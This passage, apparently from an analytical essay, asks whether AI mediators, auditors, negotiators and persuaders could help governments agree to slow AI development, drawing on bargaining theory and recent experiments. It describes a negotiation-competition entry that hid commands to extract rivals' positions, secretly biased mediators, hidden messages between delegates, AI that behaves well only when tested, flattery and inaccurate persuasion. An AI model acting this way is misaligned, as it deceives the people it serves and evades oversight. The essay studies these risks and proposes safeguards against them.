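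Forethought considers the facilitator fairly feasible and points to an early precedent, the Habermas Machine, which researchers presented in *Science* in 2024. It drafted statements that a group's members could jointly endorse, and Forethought reports that participants got some value from it. Success with group statements is weak evidence about treaties, though, because governments that sign a slowdown give something up and rely on their rivals to do the same, while people can endorse a statement without giving anything up.

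### A go-between for secrets

Sometimes a deal fails because the facts that would support it are secret. For these cases, Forethought proposes a confidential AI auditor. Two organisations first agree on the auditor and on the questions it should answer. The auditor then reads the first organisation's records and asks for anything that seems missing. It reports to both organisations its answers, how good its access was, and whether it came across attempts to mislead it. Finally, the operator deletes the records from the auditor's servers.

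Under an agreement on AI, an AI auditor might check whether a company had trained any model above the permitted size. The other government would get the answer without seeing the model, its users' data or the training methods. Human inspectors can't offer quite the same assurance, because their memories can't be deleted afterward as an AI's can. An AI auditor might therefore meet China's objection to inspections that expose its companies' models.

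Forethought says the kind of security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. An auditor that reads only what its host supplies might be reading forgeries, and Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. Both governments would also need good reason to believe that the hardware couldn't secretly keep or transmit what the auditor had read.

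### What faster bargaining cannot remove

Even a perfectly secure mediator has to rely on what the parties tell it, and they may have good reason to lie. A government that admits how badly it wants a slowdown invites its rival to ask for more. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no way of bargaining fully solves this problem.

Their theorem concerns a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. If it is worth more to the buyer, both would gain from a sale at some price. The two sides can't be sure in advance that such a price exists. According to the theorem, no voluntary bargaining process can guarantee a sale whenever both could gain, unless an outsider contributes money.

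Suppose an object's value to the seller and its value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each names a price in secret, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. When both play as well as they can against each other, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she asks for $51.67 and he offers $48.33. They don't trade, although both would have gained at $50.

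These strategies produce a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would give the two sides a larger total gain on average. People will report their values honestly only if the process leaves them enough of the gain. In this example, the gain is large enough for that only if the gap between the two values averages at least $50 across the sales that take place. If a sale took place whenever the buyer's value was higher, the gap would average only $33.33, so the process has to rule out the sales with the smallest gaps. If it allows only sales with a gap of at least *g*, the average gap is *g* + (100 − *g*)/3, which reaches 50 when *g* is 25.

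*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this best process with a much cruder one, a fixed price of $50 that each side can accept or reject. The table gives the results in units of $100, so a gap of $25 appears as 1/4. It also includes a broker who controls all trade and wants the largest profit.

| Process | When a sale happens | Average total gain | Share of the possible gain |
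|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale (needs outside money) | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary process | Gap of at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | Gap of at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The best process misses seven in every sixteen worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least at stake, so it loses only 16% of the possible gain. The simple fixed price already captures 75% of the gain, so the best process adds only about nine percentage points.

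A more discreet mediator can't get past 84% either, because the proof also covers a broker to whom both sides report in confidence. Such a broker could reproduce the result of any haggling by asking both sides for their values and working out what each would have done. A side that gains by bluffing in the haggling would therefore also gain by lying to the broker. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that a process can make one side fully honest only by giving it the entire gain, so making both sides honest takes twice the gain that exists, and an outsider would have to make up the difference. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do better by misleading its mediator, and hopes to make those occasions rare or hard to recognise.

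The percentages don't carry over to a treaty, which covers many issues and has no single price, but the motive to bluff does. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) gives international agreements as an example of negotiations over several connected issues, and notes that private information seriously hinders mutually beneficial deals. This problem shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers and is worst with one of each, which is close to the position of the United States and China.

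It can also disappear between two parties if both are certain they have something to gain. If everyone knew the object was worth at most $40 to the seller and at least $60 to the buyer, both would always accept a price of $50. Two governments that plainly regarded a race as a disaster would be closer to this position than two that doubted the danger. A change in what leaders believe could therefore make them keener to bargain and also make bargaining easier.

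### Checking facts instead of asking for them

The theorem assumes that the mediator learns each side's value only from that side. A trusted auditor could check those values against evidence, so the assumption would no longer hold. If the auditor can establish from the seller's records that the object is worth $40 to her, she can't gain by claiming that it is worth $50. A mediator who knows both true values can find an acceptable price whenever one exists. A confidential mediator without the auditor's evidence can't always do this, however intelligent the mediator is.

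An auditor could check only part of a government's bargaining position. It could count chips, confirm that a training run had stopped, or verify that a company's own tests had found its model evading controls. But no file records exactly how much risk a president would accept or how long voters would tolerate a slowdown. Other facts, such as instructions to negotiators, are in files that no government would hand over. A government might also refuse the audit. Refusal would look suspicious, but governments have many innocent reasons to keep a rival's software away from their records.

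Confirming even a few facts could help. If an auditor reported that a rival's best models had failed serious safety tests, a doubtful government might take the danger more seriously, and the rival wouldn't have to publish the tests. The commitment problem would remain even if both sides bargained honestly, because a later government could break the deal.

### What AI negotiators have done so far

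In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, a team led from MIT (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) ran a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI systems. The team recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the negotiators' instructions. Every negotiator ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, and faced every other in three everyday scenarios: buying a chair, renting a home and agreeing on the terms of a job.

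AI negotiators with warmer instructions reached deals more often but got less for themselves from each one. More dominant negotiators got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. The best all-round entry instructed the AI to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it said anything. That entry reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it created, the value it kept and its counterparts' satisfaction.

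Good diplomats prepare much the same way, but AI can do it every time without tiring. It may also be better at staying composed. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that few people can stay both very warm and very dominant through a whole negotiation, while AI agents can do so reliably, even when the other side is hostile.

The competition entry that kept the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made rival AIs reveal their bargaining positions, then used what it learned to press for better terms. The rivals rated it among the least satisfactory counterparts in the competition. An AI delegate for a government would know some of that government's most sensitive secrets, and the other side could try to extract them with every message. Newer models may resist these commands, but an intelligence agency would try much harder than the competition's entrants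 did.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators with real possessions and real money. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude, its AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Their AI agents then traded without consulting them again, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Claude had interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A government would presumably want an AI negotiator to ask more questions before acting on its behalf.

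Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, without telling the participants, in which each of them had a 50% chance of getting the company's smallest model instead of its strongest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65 and the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38.

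The participants didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker model got them.

Instructions made a large difference in the MIT-led competition. In Anthropic's market, an instruction to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, and the choice of model mattered much more. The two results are compatible because everyone in the competition used the same model. Together they suggest that clever instructions may not make up for a weaker AI.

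Both experiments differ greatly from talks between rival states. The participants in Anthropic's market were volunteers and colleagues, and a buyer could look at the snowboard before taking it home. The competition's landlords and tenants were simulated. The results are good evidence that AI can find and close ordinary deals for someone, but they provide hardly any evidence about agreements that one side might secretly break or delegates that a hostile state is trying to corrupt.

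### A deal can beat no deal and still be unfair

Suppose an agreement would bring two governments a total gain of 100, and without it they would gain nothing. An AI mediator could propose 50 for each. But suppose its developer has secretly made it favour the first government, so it proposes 60 for the first and 40 for the second. The second government can confirm that 40 is better than nothing, as far as it can predict the agreement's effects, but it still gets 10 less than it would from an even split.

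*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) describes a mediator with this kind of power. Two parties must each choose a format for their AI negotiators to communicate in. If both choose the first format, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the second format, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different formats, each loses 2. The mediator picks a format and promises a payment to either party that chooses it when the other doesn't. Both then choose that format, so the mediator decides which party gets 5 without having to pay anything.

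Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe a fairer solution, a random draw between the two formats, which gives each party 4 on average. After the draw, neither party can do better by ignoring the result. Another advantage is that both parties can watch the draw.

An uneven split does not prove bias, either. Suppose the first government could get 30 without an agreement and the second could get 10. An agreement worth 100 would add 60 to their combined total. Sharing that 60 equally would give the first government 60 in all and the second 40. An honest mediator that expected the first government to do better in a race would propose the same split as a corrupt one that favored it. To tell which kind of mediator they had, the governments would have to agree on who would win the race, which is one of the things they dispute.

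The parties also can't be sure that they have the best deal available. If one mediator proposes a deal worth 40 to each side and another then finds one worth 50 to each, both governments can see that the second is better. Christiano's point that checking is easier than inventing applies to this comparison, because anybody can expose a poor proposal by producing a better one. Showing that no better deal exists is much harder. It could mean searching a trillion packages, and only someone who knows both sides' secrets can search them properly.

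Bias is easier to find across many deals than in one. Participants in Project Deal saw the results from all four markets side by side and still didn't notice that the weaker model had cost them money. Anthropic found the difference by comparing the prices of the same items across the markets. Governments could run a similar test by giving an AI mediator thousands of invented disputes, then the same disputes with the two countries' names swapped. If the same country tended to get the larger share both times, even though the bargaining positions had been switched, the mediator would be biased. Nobody could test a human mediator this way. But the method would fail if the AI recognised the invented disputes and behaved well only in those.

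### Safeguards against a biased mediator

A government could have its own AI examine every proposal and argue for better terms. This would help it notice that it was getting only 40, but would protect the side with the weaker AI less. Project Deal suggests that such a side can lose without realising it. In talks about AI, the difference between the two sides' models is part of the dispute, and the government that is behind would have good reason to exclude AI delegates.

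The two sides could agree to use the same model, which would remove the gap in ability but make the delegates less independent. Suppose each delegate misses a slanted clause 10% of the time. Both would miss it only 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 10% of the time if shared training led them to make the same mistakes. A delegate might also praise a mediocre deal to please its own government. Forethought says that getting an AI to serve its principal's real interests, rather than just flatter the principal, is an unsolved problem.

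Another safeguard is to publish how the mediator works. Forethought suggests looking for ways to show exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with both parties. This could expose a crude trick, such as a hidden instruction to favour one country. It would reveal much less about a bias the mediator picked up in training, because developers can't reliably read a model's aims from its internals. Publication would also let each side test lies on the mediator to find which work best.

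Even an openly stated aim may favour one party. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two parties choose AI negotiators and a mediator bans one of the available tools. The ban raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. The first party's payoff rises from 3.90 to 4.62, but the second's falls from 3.90 to 3.85. A mediator that announced it would maximise the total, and did so, would leave the second party slightly worse off than without mediation.

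Simple rules are much easier to check. With a fixed price, each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Kang and Vondrák proved that when both sides' values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the average value always captures at least half of the possible gain. In the $0 to $100 example, the parties would give up about nine percentage points for a rule they could check without AI. Plan A's rule that both countries raise their capability ceilings at the same time and by the same amount has a similar appeal. Governments might do well to let AI search for promising packages and use a simple public rule to divide the benefits.

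The parties could also use several mediators. If three systems each propose a division and the parties take the middle one, a single corrupt system can't push the result outside the range of the other two. Competition would also limit how much a mediator could profit from its position. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker who controls all trade makes the most money by blocking many worthwhile deals. But three mediators from similar developers may share a bias, and each has to see the parties' secrets. If each independently had a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 6%.

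Separate AI systems might also communicate in ways their owners can't see. Two delegates could pass information through the wording of ordinary messages, or a mediator could send what it learned back to its developer. Governments could make the delegates fill in forms with fixed fields instead of writing freely. This would leave less room for hidden messages, but also for the unusual proposals that are much of the reason to use AI.

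These safeguards all protect the negotiating parties, not outsiders. Forethought warns that confidential bargaining tools could help AI companies collude against the rest of society, or help a small group plan a coup. Two great powers could also use a neutral mediator to reach an agreement that is fair to both but harms countries that never saw the terms.

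## Could AI persuade leaders and the public without manipulating them?

Even an unbiased mediator can't get governments to slow down if they see nothing to fear, and many policymakers still don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The obvious remedy is to persuade them, and AI is already good at persuasion. But AI could probably also convince people of a danger that didn't exist, so a leader who changed their mind would not necessarily have heard good reasons to do so.

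### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning instead of informing it. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and arguments they can weigh for themselves. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what the examples have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions by whether they stress trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason.

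Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum take the first approach. They hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers an advertisement that works through a bias its viewers don't know they have, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice.

Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Other philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery also count making someone feel an emotion the situation doesn't justify, such as guilt. But manipulation may not require trickery, since a group of teenagers can pressure a friend into smoking without deceiving him about anything.

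Definitions of manipulation based on pressure cover the case of the teenagers. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has neither forced nor convinced him. Most philosophers who stress pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation, since people can be deceived without being pressured.

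These definitions give different verdicts on an AI adviser that wants a minister to support a treaty:

| What the adviser does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out the evidence, including its weaknesses | No | No | No |
| Quietly leaves out every reassuring test result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raises the subject at every meeting until the minister gives in | No | No | Yes |
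| Openly shows a frightening film about a real danger | No | Only if the fear is excessive | No |

Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. An AI trained to produce whatever replies change the most minds would fit this definition, even if nobody at the company that trained it meant to mislead anyone.

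### How persuasive is AI?

Researchers have built systems roughly like this to measure how persuasive they are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the position the AI defended than people who had no persuasive conversation.

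In one version, the AI drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence increased persuasion more than any other instruction, but it also reduced accuracy. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that an AI using every method at its best would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

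Persuasion does not seem to depend on falsehood, though. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Another training method made models' claims nearly five percentage points more accurate and did not make the models less persuasive. A developer who cared about honesty could therefore probably keep most of the persuasive effect, while training only for persuasion would also tend to produce more false claims.

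An experiment with voters also suggested that AI persuades mainly through facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The AI moved the preferences of more than 2,300 Americans by an average of about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Forbidding the AI to use facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, while forbidding it to tailor its arguments to the person made no significant difference. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

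Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on how people vote at less than one percentage point. Even the American result is large by that standard, although it is based on ratings on a scale rather than votes.

There is little evidence so far for the common fear that AI will work out each person's weak spots and exploit them. In the British experiments, giving the AI personal information about participants added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

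### AI against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Their experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

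| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

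The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

People were bad at judging those claims. Participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied whether few or many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

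Whether this amounts to manipulation depends on why a large number of claims persuades people, and Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might improve the odds of including the one argument a person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons, at least when the claims are true. In the third, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut that works equally well for a bad case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, so nobody yet knows how much of the AI's success was rational persuasion.

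The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave participants £1 each, and canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to get them to give some of it to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These effects faded. Among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new £1 after about four and a half months.

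Deep canvassing is a useful comparison because its effects last unusually long. A canvasser talks with a voter for some time, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. In field experiments that political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020, these conversations shifted attitudes towards immigrants by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a shift of 2 points, which is about the size of the AI's remaining effect. The topics and audiences differed too much for a precise comparison, but AI's lasting effect looks much less extraordinary than its immediate one.

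The two methods also seem to work differently. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, arguments had no effect without an exchange of stories. When Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models to imitate deep canvassing, the models were less persuasive than when told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

### Would it work on a head of state?

The participants in these experiments had signed up for paid online surveys. A president has advisers, donors and allies, some of whom would argue against a slowdown as soon as the AI had made its case. The president would also face political consequences for changing course, while a survey participant can move a slider without any.

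How easily AI can persuade leaders may depend heavily on how much they have already heard. AI moved Canadians and Poles more than Americans, plausibly in part because most Americans had firm views about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. If the head of CeSIA is right that most influential policymakers have never seriously discussed catastrophic risk, a first conversation might affect them as much as AI affected the Canadians. A conversation would probably have less effect on someone like Scott Bessent, who has heard the case for slowing down and cares more about staying ahead of China.

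In the earlier model of a race, a government that put the danger at 25% would keep an agreement if inspectors caught at least 20% of violations. If a conversation raised its estimate by 13 points, a detection rate of about 11% would be enough. But if that increase shrank to 1.9 points within months, the required rate would rise back to about 19%. This is only an illustration, because agreement with a policy isn't the same as an estimate of danger. Still, it suggests that one impressive conversation would do little to sustain an agreement that has to last ten years.

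Leaders mostly hear from people they know, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders their audience already trusts. AI could instead train those people. The researchers tried this with 43 of the debaters, who spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the AI's skill may come from typing speed, which a day of training can't give a trusted adviser.

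Written briefings would be easier to fit into a leader's routine. Hackenburg and colleagues found in the 2025 experiments that a single 200-word persuasive message shifted people's views by 6 to 7 points. A good speechwriter might do as well, but AI could write a separate briefing for every legislator in the world and answer their questions afterwards.

AI could also influence elected leaders by persuading the public, because those leaders care what voters think. AI can hold millions of conversations at once, but outside a paid survey, people have to choose to spend 15 minutes discussing AI policy with a machine, and few may do so. Those who do could also encounter AI systems arguing the other way.

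### How true statements can mislead

An AI adviser's briefing can mislead officials even if they check every sentence and find it true, because the adviser decided what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 article by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, showed how much an adviser can gain from this choice.

A hypothetical president thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, and will sign a treaty only if that estimate rises to at least 50%. The president's adviser wants a signature whether or not the danger is real. If the AI isn't tested, the president won't sign. A perfect test would reveal the danger whenever it was real, so the president would sign 30% of the time.

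The adviser chooses a different test. It always raises the alarm when the danger is real, but also raises it in three out of every seven cases when there is no danger. In 100 such situations, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| There is no danger | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The alarm is right in 30 of the 60 cases in which it sounds, so a president who hears it puts the danger at 50% and signs. The adviser gets a signature 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test. Yet the adviser has reported everything truthfully, and the president knows how the test works and has drawn the correct conclusion from its result.

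No adviser can raise the chance of signing above 60% if the president understands the tests. Before seeing the results, the president puts the danger at 30%, so the president's estimates afterwards must average 30% too. The president signs only if the estimate is at least 50%. If the president signs with probability *s*, then *s* × 50% can't exceed 30%, so *s* can't exceed 60%.

The president gains nothing from this advice. A threshold of 50% implies that signing a needless treaty is as bad as ignoring a real danger. Without advice, the president would ignore a real danger in 30 cases out of 100. With the adviser's test, the president would instead sign a needless treaty in 30 cases out of 100. A perfect test would prevent all of these mistakes.

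An adviser can do even better by hiding how it chose the evidence. Suppose a test catches a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. A single alarm should raise the president's estimate of the danger from 30% to 63%. Now suppose the adviser runs five such tests independently and reports one alarm without mentioning the other four results. At least one test will raise an alarm 77% of the time, and the president will sign each time. A president who knew that at least one of five tests had raised an alarm would put the danger at only 39% and refuse.

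Someone checking the briefing line by line would approve both advisers' work. Under the hidden-influence definition, only the adviser that concealed the four tests is manipulating the president. The other steers the president openly, by designing a test that suits its own aim. To catch either adviser, the president's staff would have to ask which tests it had considered, which it had run and who had chosen them.

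### Does an extreme danger excuse manipulation?

Suppose the danger is real and honest argument has failed, but a manipulative message would get the treaty signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers would condemn the interrogator. Many think manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important, such as saving lives, can outweigh it. Anyone who accepts this and believes AI may kill everybody has a serious argument for manipulating a president.

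But the interrogator knows that there is a bomb, while estimates of AI risk differ enormously and can change a great deal within a year, as Greenblatt's did. Someone who persuades a president by methods that work regardless of the truth also loses a chance to be corrected, because a president who can weigh the evidence might spot a flaw in it. And the terrorist has no right to keep the bomb's location secret, but a president has a duty to weigh a treaty's drawbacks before signing it.

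The excuse also depends on there being no honest alternative. The experiments suggest there usually is one, since giving facts made the AI more persuasive and making things up did not. That finding comes from conversations about ordinary policies and may not hold for leaders with strong opposing interests, but nobody has shown that manipulation works on them either.

Honest persuasion can appeal to emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does to people don't seem manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. On the trickery definition, a frightening account of AI risk is manipulative only if it creates more fear than the evidence justifies. A 5% chance of catastrophe surely justifies some fear, though it is hard to say how much.

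Some philosophers think the wrongness of manipulation is overstated. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that many valuable relationships, including romantic ones, involve some manipulation. Massimo Renzo disagrees with this kind of view. He argues that manipulators turn people's capacity to respond to reasons against them, even when acting for those people's good. Renzo's account seems to fit treaties better, because a government's signature is supposed to express its judgement that the terms are worth accepting, while a romance isn't expected to express such a judgement. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid. Voters who accepted years of slower growth because of a misleading campaign would have a similar complaint.

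Manipulation also has a practical drawback, because an agreement has to last long after the conversation that produced it. Suppose honest persuasion has a 40% chance of getting a treaty signed and manipulation has a 60% chance. Suppose too that exposure of the manipulation would end the treaty, and that nothing else would. If the risk of exposure is 10% each year, the secret has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Manipulation then has a 21% chance of producing a treaty that lasts a decade, compared with 40% for honest persuasion. With these invented figures, manipulation is the more likely to produce a lasting treaty only if the annual risk of exposure is below about 4%. The calculation also leaves out that exposure would give people good reason to distrust later warnings about AI.

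### Campaigning on something else

Campaigners already face a milder version of this dilemma. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. CFG recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to create public demand for rules that would also reduce larger risks.

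If AI really does threaten jobs and harm children, campaigners who say so are giving people good reasons, so they aren't manipulating anyone under the trickery definition. Some philosophers would still object if the campaigners hid their real purpose. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Campaigners could meet his objection by saying openly that they are also worried about human extinction, even if they spend most of their time on jobs.

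There is also the practical objection that voters worried about jobs may demand retraining programmes, and those worried about children may demand age limits. Neither would stop a company from building a superintelligence, and a government that had promised these measures would have no mandate for a costly treaty with China.

Organisations can also weaken a message until it leaves out their main concern. *Best practices already exist*, another version of the CeSIA essay, describes how about ten civil-society organisations that privately believe in existential risk signed a joint document that named no risks. They deceived nobody, and a vague document can keep a coalition together. But policymakers who read it would not have learned what the signatories feared, and might reasonably have concluded that they weren't very worried.

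### Which safeguards would help?

The easiest safeguard is to tell people that they are talking to an AI that is trying to persuade them. Participants in the voter experiments knew this, and many still changed their views (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label lets people refuse the conversation, which matters for consent, but it offers little protection once they have begun.

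Disclosure would help more if it covered the adviser's aims and methods. Vargiu and Nai want developers to disclose what they trained their systems to achieve. A rule could also require a president's adviser to register each test before running it and publish every result. That would expose the adviser that hid four of its five tests, but it wouldn't stop the one that openly chose a slanted test, so someone else should choose at least some of the tests.

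An opposing adviser could do that. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In the president's case, an adviser who opposed the treaty would have reason to re-examine the 60 alarms, because half of them are false. The treaty's supporter would then want to show which alarms were genuine. Gentzkow and Kamenica found in later work that, under idealised conditions, competition between advisers with directly opposed aims reveals the whole truth.

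Real conditions are less favourable. Tests cost money, and none can show for certain what a future superintelligence would do. One side may have a much more persuasive AI than the other. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could bias such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers have a stake in AI policy, since a treaty would restrict their business.

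Software could help readers notice misleading rhetoric. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that breaks a text into claims, checks them against the text's cited sources, and highlights exaggerations, loaded language and misquotations. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading might take three million tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. This would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds, which is too expensive for most everyday reading but easily affordable for a treaty briefing.

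Such a tool would be good at catching a citation that doesn't support the sentence it follows, but it couldn't easily detect that the briefing had left out a test. It might also flag a true and alarming statement as emotional language, which would favour whichever side was defending the status quo. Readers could use its highlights as an excuse to dismiss any argument that contained one.

A limit on how much the AI may write has more experimental support. In the experiment that tested this, limiting AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points, from roughly 14, and gave its audience fewer claims to keep track of. But participants also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. A sensible compromise might be a short briefing with a few central claims, each with its source, and a longer document for the president's staff to check.

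Developers could also test AI systems for honesty before anyone uses them as advisers. Forethought proposes the same kind of name-swapping test that could expose a biased mediator. For advice on AI risk, a tester might ask a system to brief two ministers, one who favours a treaty and one who opposes it. If it told the supporter that the chance of a catastrophe was 30% and the opponent that it was 5%, it would be telling at least one of them what they wanted to hear.

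Forethought also proposes scoring the probabilities a system gives. About 80% of the events to which it assigns an 80% chance should happen. This works well for elections and product launches, but a good record on such questions, like Greenblatt's on AI progress, is weak evidence that estimates of catastrophe are accurate. Forethought's suggested "pedantic mode" would reward a system for avoiding statements that a reader could interpret as false. A system could pass that test too and still choose a slanted set of facts.

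A simpler safeguard is for governments to wait. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. A president who had read the opposing case, seen the results of every test and still favoured the treaty two months later would have better grounds for signing than one who had just finished a conversation with an AI. Negotiations usually take at least that long, so waiting would do little harm unless the danger was very close.

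## Could AI design better institutions, and how would people test them?

A government that signs a treaty needs rules that still work when other members try to get around them. Plan A, for example, has no procedure for deciding when to raise its capability ceiling, so somebody would have to design one. Designers would face similar choices throughout the institution that runs the treaty:

| Part of the institution | A choice for its designers | How a member could exploit a poor choice |
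|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | Whether one government can block a higher ceiling | Block everything until it wins an unrelated concession |
| Inspection schedule | Announced or random visits | Move hidden chips before the inspectors arrive |
| Penalties | How large they are and who collects them | Cheat whenever the gain exceeds the likely fine |
| Benefit sharing | Equal shares, or shares that depend on contributions | Take the benefits and contribute as little as possible |
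| Trigger for a pause | Which test result stops development | Prepare models to score just below the trigger |

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Suppose a company would gain $20 million from a secret training run, and inspectors have a 25% chance of catching it. A $50 million fine would cost the company $12.5 million on average, so cheating would be profitable. With a fine above $80 million, cheating would lose money on average, even for a company that thinks the treaty is foolish.

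Voting rules are harder to settle. Suppose two regulators each have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 20% chance of rejecting a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a dangerous model is approved 1% of the time, but a safe one is rejected 36% of the time. If one approval is enough, the figures are 19% and 4%. AI could compare far more rules than a committee could, but people would still have to decide how many safe models they would delay to prevent one dangerous release.

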